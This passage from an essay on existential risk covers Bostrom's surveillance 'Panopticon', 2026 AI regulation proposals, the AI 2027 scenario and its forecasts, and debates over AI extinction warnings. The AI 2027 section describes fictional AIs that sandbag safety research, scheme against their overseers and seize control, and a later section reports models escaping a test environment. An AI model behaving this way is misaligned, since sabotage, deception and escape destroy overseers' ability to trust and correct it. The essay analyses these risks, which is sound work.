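The remaining option is preventive policing, for which Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" where everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar fitted with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the footage and alerts an officer if the wearer does something suspicious, and the officer can ask for an explanation or send a drone or the police. Bostrom estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. States that refused to monitor their citizens would endanger everyone else, so a world authority or one dominant superpower would need the power to compel them.

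He also argues that governments may need to build the system early, because a blogger might post instructions for a weapon hours after a laboratory publishes a result, while the cameras, software and political support would take years to put in place. A government could install the system and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which brings risks even if nobody intends to activate it.

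The scheme's weak point is its error rate. Suppose the software flagged all 8,300 would-be destroyers and only one innocent person in a thousand. It would still flag 8.3 million innocent people, a thousand for each real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people per plotter. Even that ratio would require the software to flag no more than one innocent person in ten thousand. Officers could check alarms before arresting anyone, but they would have almost no real plotters to learn from.

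### His caveats and his critics

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not recommend the Panopticon all things considered. He lists dangers, including despots whom nobody could overthrow and a world government captured by a bad ideology, and leaves it to others to weigh them against the benefits. For the present he suggests narrower steps, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

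Cremer and Kemp, who object more broadly to the field's techno-utopian assumptions, think such caveats would not restrain a government. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", rulers' habit of answering threats by seizing emergency powers that then become permanent. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and fear of sudden nuclear war led it to give the president sole power to launch nuclear missiles. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. The causation may partly run the other way, since governments probably take more powers when a disaster is going badly.

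Cremer and Kemp's best point is that the most likely makers of a black ball are armies, powerful states and very large technology firms, which also control the means of surveillance. Putting a collar on every citizen would not stop them. Bostrom partly agrees, since he grants that stronger control at home may make wars between states worse. Cremer and Kemp would rather ban dangerous technologies, and point to the 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have ended most research on weather weapons.

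The economist Robin Hanson objects, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that "bad cases make bad law". He has seen no data series showing that small groups can do more and more harm. This is a good reply to the claim that the world is visibly becoming more vulnerable. But Bostrom's hypothesis is about inventions that nobody has made yet, and it gives no date, so years without a catastrophe cannot refute it as long as technology keeps developing.

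Defenders can answer that Bostrom's argument is conditional. He says what would be necessary if the urn held a black ball, so readers who doubt that premise need not accept the surveillance collar. This reading is correct, and it distinguishes him from Ehrlich, who asserted his premise without any doubt. But Song's argument was conditional too. He and his colleagues said China needed to limit couples to one child if it wanted to reach $1,000 per person by 2000, which the government already wanted to do.

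The overpopulation scare fits Bostrom's scheme. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that each couple enjoys its children while everyone shares the cost of feeding them, which is the structure of type 2b, and he called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of the world's people dying would then have meant 525 million deaths, which is within the "hundreds of millions" that the Ehrlichs expected to starve. Someone who believed them could have used Bostrom's reasoning to justify compulsory birth control, and would have been wrong only about the forecast. The safety of his reasoning therefore depends on how good the evidence for the danger is, but his point about timing implies that governments should build the means of control before they have much evidence.

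Compulsion is not always wrong, though, and ordinary arms control also restricts people. Countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention must make it a crime for private persons to own such weapons, and inspectors can enter factories. These rules mainly affect people who handle certain dangerous materials, and chemical weapons had already killed many thousands before the ban. Courts can also limit the rules. In 2014, the US Supreme Court ruled that the American law implementing the convention did not cover a woman who had spread chemicals on a rival's door handle. Women in Chinese villages had no such court to protect them from population control in 1983.

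### The proposals for AI

In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Bostrom gives the race to build superintelligence as a possible case of type 2a. The leading developer might have to choose between releasing its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. That analysis implies restraining the developers, which the two main American proposals of 2026 aim to do.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department. It has not become law. The Act would mostly restrict the companies and laboratories that build such systems. How far it would extend beyond them depends on the list of traits, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize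 Today's AI...* (2026) objects that the list covers systems already in use. If so, the ban could affect universities, small firms and perhaps individuals who modify downloaded models.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sets out a narrower plan. Laboratories building the strongest models would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on site. The government could block a risky training run, and a laboratory might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These duties would fall on a handful of companies, not on the public. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. That suspicion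 is reasonable because the plan covers Amodei's own company, but it is a different worry from forced sterilisation.

Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reports that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in early December. A senator's speech has no legal effect, but if a president declared a national emergency over AI, many statutes would give the government extra powers that Congress had not written with AI in mind. A ban passed by Congress would at least set out its own limits.

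Restricting a few laboratories works only while few people can build a dangerous technology. If an AI system able to design a deadly virus could run on a home computer, rules for companies would come too late. Governments would then face the problem of "easy nukes", for which Bostrom could find no general remedy except to watch everyone. Supporters of early limits on developers can therefore argue that these limits protect ordinary people's privacy as well as their lives. That argument, too, depends on a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do.

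## AI 2027 and the scenario method

Amodei and Sanders want to restrain AI laboratories because of what their systems may soon be able to do. The best-known picture of that future is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company builds machines that outdo people at everything, and those machines kill nearly everyone a few years later. Its method came from nuclear strategists of the 1950s.

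### From RAND to Shell

In the 1950s Herman Kahn worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Nobody had experience of war between nuclear powers, so Kahn wrote step-by-step accounts of how one might begin, spread and end. He called these stories scenarios, a word from the film industry. RAND also ran war games, in which people play the governments and an umpire decides what their moves lead to. The writer of a scenario decides what everyone does, whereas players in a war game can surprise the organisers. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as invented sequences of events that draw attention to causes and to points where people could decide differently.

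Businesses learned the method from the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack's planning team wrote scenarios in the early 1970s. In some of them, the oil-producing countries held back supply and the price jumped, so Shell's managers had already thought about this when it happened in late 1973. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) credits scenario planning with helping Shell do much better than its competitors, though much of that story comes from Wack himself. He gave managers several scenarios at once, because a scenario is meant to help people think, not to predict what will happen. It has to be plausible, but a detailed one is never likely. If a story has twenty steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 1 percent chance (0.8²⁰) of happening.

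### Writing the story

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had written a scenario in which he got many things wrong but foresaw American limits on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. His co-authors on AI 2027 were Eli Lifland, who leads the rankings of a RAND forecasting competition; Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

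The group extended past trends in computing power and test scores, ran about 25 tabletop exercises (small war games) and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached the end, they discarded the draft and repeated the process.

AI 2027 could not simply present the most likely event for each month. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that if something drastic has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that it doesn't happen. A story written that way would be far too calm, because the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. He now suspects that AI 2027 included too few strange events.

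### From coding assistant to takeover

The fictional company is called OpenBrain, and each of its AI systems helps to build the next.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Speed of research on algorithms (people without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a useful coding assistant | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human coder | 4 |
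| June 2027 | Agent-3, in hundreds of thousands of copies | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human AI researcher | 50 |

In the AI 2027 scenario, copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, in March 2027. Research goes only four times as fast because OpenBrain has limited computing power for experiments. In June, algorithmic research is ten times as fast, but AI progress as a whole is only about five times as fast, because algorithms supply about half of it and extra computing power supplies the rest. By December 2027, OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every mental task.

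Meanwhile China merges its AI research into one national effort, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2. In September OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Someone leaks their memo about this to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with China two months behind.

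In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's own goals, and officials come to depend on the successor's advice. The United States and China rapidly build robot factories, then agree to replace both countries' AIs with a joint one, which secretly serves only the machines. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works, and people stay in control.

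Lifland and his coauthors wrote the race ending first. They added the other partly because they feared that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried to write a version in which people had much longer to make the machines safe, but could not make the international politics believable. Writing scenarios helps expose such problems, since it is easy to recommend a long international slowdown in general terms without noticing how hard it would be to get one. He also puts the chance that such machines would kill everyone below 50 percent, because keeping people alive would take few of their resources. By Bostrom's definition, a permanent loss of control could still be an existential catastrophe.

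### Games about the same race

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study existential risk began developing a similar war game, Intelligence Rising, in 2017. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", a chart of how advances depend on one another. No team knows what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out the combined result and adjusts each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. The facilitator also decides how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be.

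Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Players very often stole AI models or research secrets. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own decisions. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between rivals, which usually happened only when governments imposed it. The facilitators came away more worried about war.

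These results show what people interested in AI risk expect governments and companies to do. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, and at least 39 included players who worked on AI or were training to. The three facilitators had designed the game and drew the findings from their own memories, with written records for only 17 games. The thefts in the games therefore do little to confirm the theft in *AI 2027*, whose authors move in the same circles.

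The comparison is more useful where the game and AI 2027 disagree. Teams in the game often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, while in AI 2027 OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concede in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the real gap was more like zero to two months, so the game has been more accurate on this point.

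### The curve under the story

Supplementary forecasts on the scenario's website cover computing power, security, the goals AI systems might develop, the arrival of a superhuman coder and the speed of progress after that. The forecast for the coder relied heavily on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR asks how long a coding task, in human working time, an AI system can complete. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. In early 2025 the best models could do tasks of about 15 minutes with 80 percent reliability. March 2027 was then six doublings away at the faster rate:

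15 minutes × 2⁶ = 16 hours

The scenario needs tasks that would take a person years, so the authors supposed that the doublings would keep getting quicker. If each took 10 percent less time than the last, for example, infinitely many would fit into

4 months / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Von Foerster's population curve of 1960 also reached infinity on a finite date, and actual population soon departed from it. An infinite task length is less absurd than an infinite population, because a system that can plan and correct its own mistakes might manage a task of any length. But the forecast date then depends on how fast the doubling time shortens, and a few years of data can hardly establish that rate.

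The blogger titotal criticized this part of the forecast in 2025, and Lifland accepted some of the criticisms. The authors also found that a graph they had published showed the wrong curve. By July 2025 they had pushed back their median date for the superhuman coder by a year and a half. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what task length would mean that AI had automated coding, or whether any finite length would. They now give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

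### The year in the title

AI 2027 treated 2027 as the most likely single year for the arrival of AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task. The most likely year can differ from the median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not. Suppose someone gives AGI an 8 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 14 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and the rest later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is late 2029, and there is an 80 percent chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

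Many readers nevertheless took the title as a prediction. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls the work a forecast in its headline and a "detailed fictional scenario" in its text. When the authors moved their median forecasts later, newspapers reported that an expert had postponed the end of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) argues that these articles compared the old most likely year with the new medians, which made the change look larger than it was.

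The complaint is fair, but AI 2027 had invited the confusion. It gave its goal as "predictive accuracy", and it broke Wack's rule by telling one story, with a year in the title, that splits in two only near the end. Lifland agrees that the title was part of the problem. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive.

Since then their expectations have moved in both directions:

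| Date | What the authors expected | Progress compared with the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: median of 2028 (Kokotajlo) or 2031 (Lifland) | – |
| January 2026 | AGI: median of late 2030 (Kokotajlo) or early 2035 (Lifland) | – |
| February 2026 | No new forecast | About 65 percent of the pace |
| April 2026 | Automated coding: Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | – |
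| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates than in April | 70 to 90 percent of the pace |
| November 2026 | An AI better than any human AI researcher in 2027 | Five months ahead on one measure |

### Keeping score

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their figures for 2025 with what had happened. They had expected a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and the best model reached 74.5. They had expected $18 billion in yearly revenue for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Overall, progress on the measurable items ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptions in words were on schedule. The scenario puts superintelligence 32 months after publication, so at that pace it would arrive after

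32 / 0.65 ≈ 49 months

or in mid-2029. At 75 percent of the pace, their estimate by July, it would arrive in late 2028.

The authors graded their own predictions and chose how to average the scores. They got 65 percent by averaging the categories and 75 percent by averaging the individual predictions. But they published their misses, and few forecasters have done better lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred.

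In November 2026 the assessment changed again. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. They all now expect an AI better than any human AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent, so the original scenario came closer than the models that replaced it. However, METR would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and at the low end the five-month lead would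 probably disappear.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's evidence is about automating AI research, which might not quickly produce AI that is better than experts in every other field. Progress in those fields may depend on data that takes time to collect. This is a strong objection to the second half of the scenario, where AI goes from being the best AI researcher to superintelligence in about four months.

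### Prophecy by reputation

*The Limits to Growth* had a similar reception. Many people remember it as a failed prophecy, although Meadows and colleagues gave few dates and denied making predictions. Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave dates by the month, so they have less reason to complain of being misread. Caveats also tend to get lost when powerful people take up a warning, as when Song Jian used the world modellers' techniques for China's population policy. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

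Like Meadows and colleagues, Kokotajlo's group first described a disaster and then recommended restraint. *AI 2040*, a plan the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. This date is a goal, though some readers will surely take it for another prediction.

### Does the detail mislead?

Lifland told AXRP that the danger "feels more pressing or real" to readers of a scenario than to readers of an abstract argument. That helps writers get attention, but it can also make people believe more than the evidence supports. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade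 Poland and that the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the events that could lead to a break. The invasion made the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the break. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this experiment in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008 as a warning to people who think about future disasters, so the field knew of the problem long before *AI 2027*.

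Detail can also put readers off, since a critic can pick out the strangest event and dismiss the rest. The authors' main reply is that concrete steps can be publicly shown to be wrong. Nothing that happened in 2026 could have disproved a vague warning that AI might be dangerous. In the scenario, China merges its AI research in the middle of that year, and in August the authors conceded that this had apparently not happened. The error also matters to the plot, because fear of a concentrated Chinese effort is the main reason the committee votes to keep using Agent-4.

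So far the reply holds for the pace of progress. AI 2027 made numerical predictions that were somewhat too fast for 2025 but much closer than most people's. The reply does not yet hold for the race ending. Someone who expected equally rapid progress from AI systems that do what people want would have predicted nearly the same revenues and test scores, so those successes give hardly any reason to prefer the race ending to that view. The checks on World3 had the same weakness. AI 2027 itself describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and Lifland recalls giving the particular goals chosen for Agent-4 a probability of only 10 or 20 percent.

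Checking the scenario against events will also be harder after 2027. In the race ending, people lose control around the end of that year, but the AI waits until 2030 to attack. In between, diseases disappear, incomes soar and the people who warned about AI are ridiculed. Two peaceful years would therefore not show that the ending was wrong. The industrial forecast is easier to check, since it has factories producing a million new robots a month by the end of 2028.

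## Do AI extinction warnings repeat the pattern of the 1970s?

*AI 2027* is one of many recent warnings that AI could kill everyone. Critics often answer these warnings by citing Paul Ehrlich, a scientist with a huge audience who used growth curves to forecast famines for the 1970s that never came. If the comparison holds, existential-risk studies has inherited the worst fault of the tradition it meant to improve on, predicting catastrophes that don't happen.

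### The warnings of 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no mechanism, date or probability, which must have made it easier to sign.

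Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence trained by anything like present methods would end up with alien preferences and kill every human as a side effect of pursuing them. On the book's website, they decline to say when such an AI will be developed (*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*) and say that the extinction story in the middle of the book is not a prediction (*Resources for Part II*).

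In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories see a real risk that AI will soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. They want the US government to help develop the tools that a coordinated slowdown would need, but they do not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet. By the first evening, about one in ten Anthropic employees had signed, along with one in thirty at OpenAI and one in fifty at Google DeepMind. Soares complained that the signatories were downplaying the risk, and said that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close the bridge at once.

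A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes alarm inside and outside the laboratories.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September with a post accusing the AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent and Elon Musk's as up to 20 percent. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck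 Shlegeris, who in November gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI systems with goals of their own will have ended normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war.

None of these AI warnings combines a date with certainty, as the Ehrlichs' warnings did. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to the Ehrlichs in their certainty, but they give no date. Hubinger and Shlegeris give deadlines, but think the worst will probably not happen.

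### The critics

The most direct comparison is Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). It opens with a line from Ehrlich that a reader might attribute to Yudkowsky: "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong".

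Ben Landau-Taylor gives a fuller account in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). He thinks Western societies have wanted stories of destruction by technology since the First World War, and that each story lasts a generation. Ehrlich's death the month before had prompted a wave of articles about failed prophecy. Breakthrough Journal told readers to judge present environmental warnings with "centuries of failed prophesies in mind". In September, after Coxon resigned, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) printed Coxon's words above a 1970 forecast by Ehrlich.

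These critics argue that forecasts of doom have a poor record, that fear of technology follows a social cycle largely unrelated to evidence, and that those who warn of doom slide from "this is possible" to "this is soon" and forget that people adapt.

### The record

Some of the lists of failed prophecies are careless. Lewis counts as wrong a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, because Covid-19 killed 7 million. But that figure covers only deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic, so the forecast was not far off. Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, offers six old predictions as proof that people overestimate the harm done by new technologies, but four of them underestimated home computers, online shopping, the internet's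 effect on the economy and the iPhone.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, argues on Astral Codex Ten that past false alarms do not by themselves discredit a new warning. He points out that people also worried too little about tobacco and about lead in petrol. Critics would have to show that false alarms are more common than missed dangers, and Alexander thinks nobody has done the counting. He admits that his own side argues in the same way when it recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. He also says that the overpopulation warnings never claimed everyone would die. That is true of *The Population Bomb*, though Ehrlich did once predict that the planet would lose its capacity to support humanity.

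A forecaster's own record is better evidence than the record of forecasters in general, and Yudkowsky's is poor. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, recalls that in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build an AI beyond human level around 2008 or 2010. In 2008 he imagined a few programmers in a basement making the decisive discovery with little computing power, but progress since then has taken enormous amounts of it. Garfinkel says he deliberately chose bad examples and that a full survey would look better. Yudkowsky has disowned his work from before 2003, but as far as Garfinkel knows he has never publicly discussed what these errors imply about his current confidence.

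This is a good reason not to take near-certainty on Yudkowsky's word, but a weak reason to dismiss the arguments. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) concedes that one can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". The objection also does not apply to Hubinger, Hinton or the 1,224 employees, who have their own reasons and their own records.

### Counting failed warnings

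The argument from past failures can be made exact with the rule of succession, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that warnings of a certain kind come true at an unknown rate *p*, and that before looking at any cases we think every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. If *n* warnings have all failed, the chance that the next one comes true is the average of *p*, weighted by how well each value explains the failures:

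∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

After ten failed warnings, the chance that the next one comes true is 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. If *s* of *n* warnings came true, the chance is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The result depends on which warnings we count.

| Warnings counted as the same kind | Total | Came true | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions of the apocalypse, mostly religious | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
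| Popular fears since 1918 that industrial technology would end civilisation | 7 | 0 | 11% |
| Physicists' worries that an experiment would destroy the Earth | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Warnings of mass death from any cause (invented numbers) | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| Warnings about machines more capable than people | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The figure of 200 comes from a Wikipedia list that *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) cites. The seven are the fears Landau-Taylor describes: war with ever stronger weapons, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, depletion, pollution and global warming. Even the count of seven is doubtful, because no large nuclear war has tested whether fallout or soot would end civilisation, and warming is still going on. If we keep only the failures that nobody can dispute, the fears of the 1920s and 1930s and Ehrlich's famines, *n* falls to 2 and the chance rises to 25 percent.

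The rule uses only the count, so it leaves out everything known about how the disaster would happen. The two physics worries, about burning the atmosphere and about strangelets, show the problem. Nobody who had read the calculations would have given the next such experiment a 25 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

It also assumes, oddly, that a warning has an even chance of being right when there is no record to go on. Someone might instead start out believing that one warning in a hundred comes true, and hold that belief as firmly as if they had seen a hundred cases. Seven more failures would lower their estimate only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 107. Past failures greatly change the estimate only for people who started out expecting half of all warnings to be right.

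Other writers have used different reference classes. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of the world's people within a decade, which implies a 2 percent chance of such an event each year. Raising the threshold to 10 percent of the world's people cuts the yearly chance to 0.2 percent. Over ten years, the chance is about 18 percent with the lower threshold and 2 percent with the higher one. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* notes that the historical rate of human extinction is zero. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff 2023) gathers several sets of events that an AI takeover might resemble and encourages readers to adjust the result by intuition.

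Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no comparable past cases for extinction by AI. Their point is sound, and it counts equally against critics who infer that AI is safe because earlier predictions of catastrophe were wrong.

The critics' own numbers would not justify ignoring the danger either. The estimate falls below 1 percent only after about a hundred failed warnings. Even the lowest estimate in the table, 1 in 202, means 41 million expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people now alive.

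### Living to hear the next warning

Defenders of extinction warnings also reply that nobody could ever have observed human extinction. Every observer lives in a world that survived, a point that arose in debates over particle colliders. Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies it to failed prophecies. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

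An example shows how much could depend on it. Suppose that our planet is either perfectly safe or has an even chance of being destroyed each century, and that we think the two equally likely. Then three centuries pass. A dangerous planet survives that long one time in eight. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the chance that ours is the dangerous kind falls from 50 percent to

(1/8) / (1 + 1/8) = 1/9

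or about 11 percent. If survival counts for nothing, because no observer could have seen anything else, the chance stays at 50.

A reader named Toby objected that the level of danger affects whether we exist only by affecting whether a disaster happened. Once we know that none did, our existence gives us no further evidence, and we should use the record as it stands. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports him. If fifty marksmen aim at a prisoner and all miss, he should suspect that they meant to, even though he could not have wondered about it if they had killed him. The question is still open, but Toby's view seems stronger, and if he is right, our survival counts against those who predicted disaster.

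The answer makes almost no difference to Ehrlich. A famine that killed 350 million of the 3.5 billion people alive in 1968 would have left nine in ten to notice it. If the forecast had an even chance of being right, then by 1980 survivors would have found themselves in a world that had suffered the famine with a probability of

0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47 percent

instead of 50. So the filter removes hardly anyone, and the fact that people in 1980 saw no such famine is nearly full evidence against the forecast.

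Nobody would survive to see an extinction forecast come true, but that does not excuse Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast. Somebody would have had to build the machines before they could kill anyone, and people would have been alive to see that. Nobody had built them by 2010. Warnings of extinction usually involve earlier steps that people would survive to see, and anyone can check whether those have happened.

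### The cycle of fear

Landau-Taylor describes how a scare develops. Intellectuals point out that something, taken to its extreme, would destroy civilisation, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then write a vivid account of how it could happen within a decade or two, with caveats that journalists and activists drop. The public worries for twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, though no one has refuted the warning. He contrasts this with the "coal question" of the nineteenth century, when British thinkers expected the coal to run out but the public hardly cared.

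Thelot traces the story to religion. In Christian and Jewish prophecy, a corrupt world goes through tribulation and a final crisis, then a higher power intervenes and utopia follows. In the AI version, AI causes the tribulation and the crisis, and the engineer who solves alignment is the saviour. Lewis adds that nuclear weapons, the only technology he accepts could have destroyed societies, gave film-makers a template for stories about all the others.

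All this may explain why people find a warning attractive, but it does not show whether the warning is correct. Thelot's example of the saviour in a modern story is a group of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and a true account of one on its way would follow the same plot.

There is also evidence that fear rises and falls with the danger. World population was growing at over 2 percent a year when *The Population Bomb* appeared, and worry about it faded as growth slowed to under 1 percent. Worry about nuclear war faded after 1991, while the world's arsenals shrank from a peak of about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000 today. Even the interwar fears were partly right. Politicians in the 1930s expected bombers to wipe out European civilisation. It survived, but the war killed around 7 percent of Europe's people, by Landau-Taylor's own figure, and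 bombers did destroy cities.

Public opinion on AI does not fit the cycle neatly. Less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, a poll cited in the 2023 press release found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Yet when Wennerberg asked at a book talk why opponents of data centres and people who fear extinction have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. He blames the tone of the warnings, because Hubinger mentioned extinction as if it were a curious fact and Shlegeris qualified it heavily. Coxon's post has drawn more than 110 million views, which shows attention but not necessarily agreement. Ehrlich also drew attention, including a full hour on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* in February 1970, according to Vox's *The man who bet against humanity — and lost*.

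### From possible to soon

Landau-Taylor's best point is about timing. Writers have imagined robots replacing humanity since the 1920s, so in his view the present movement has mainly added the claim that it will happen soon. He thinks that claim rests on a feeling that has been made to look rigorous with graphs. Earlier generations of AI researchers had the same feeling and were wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

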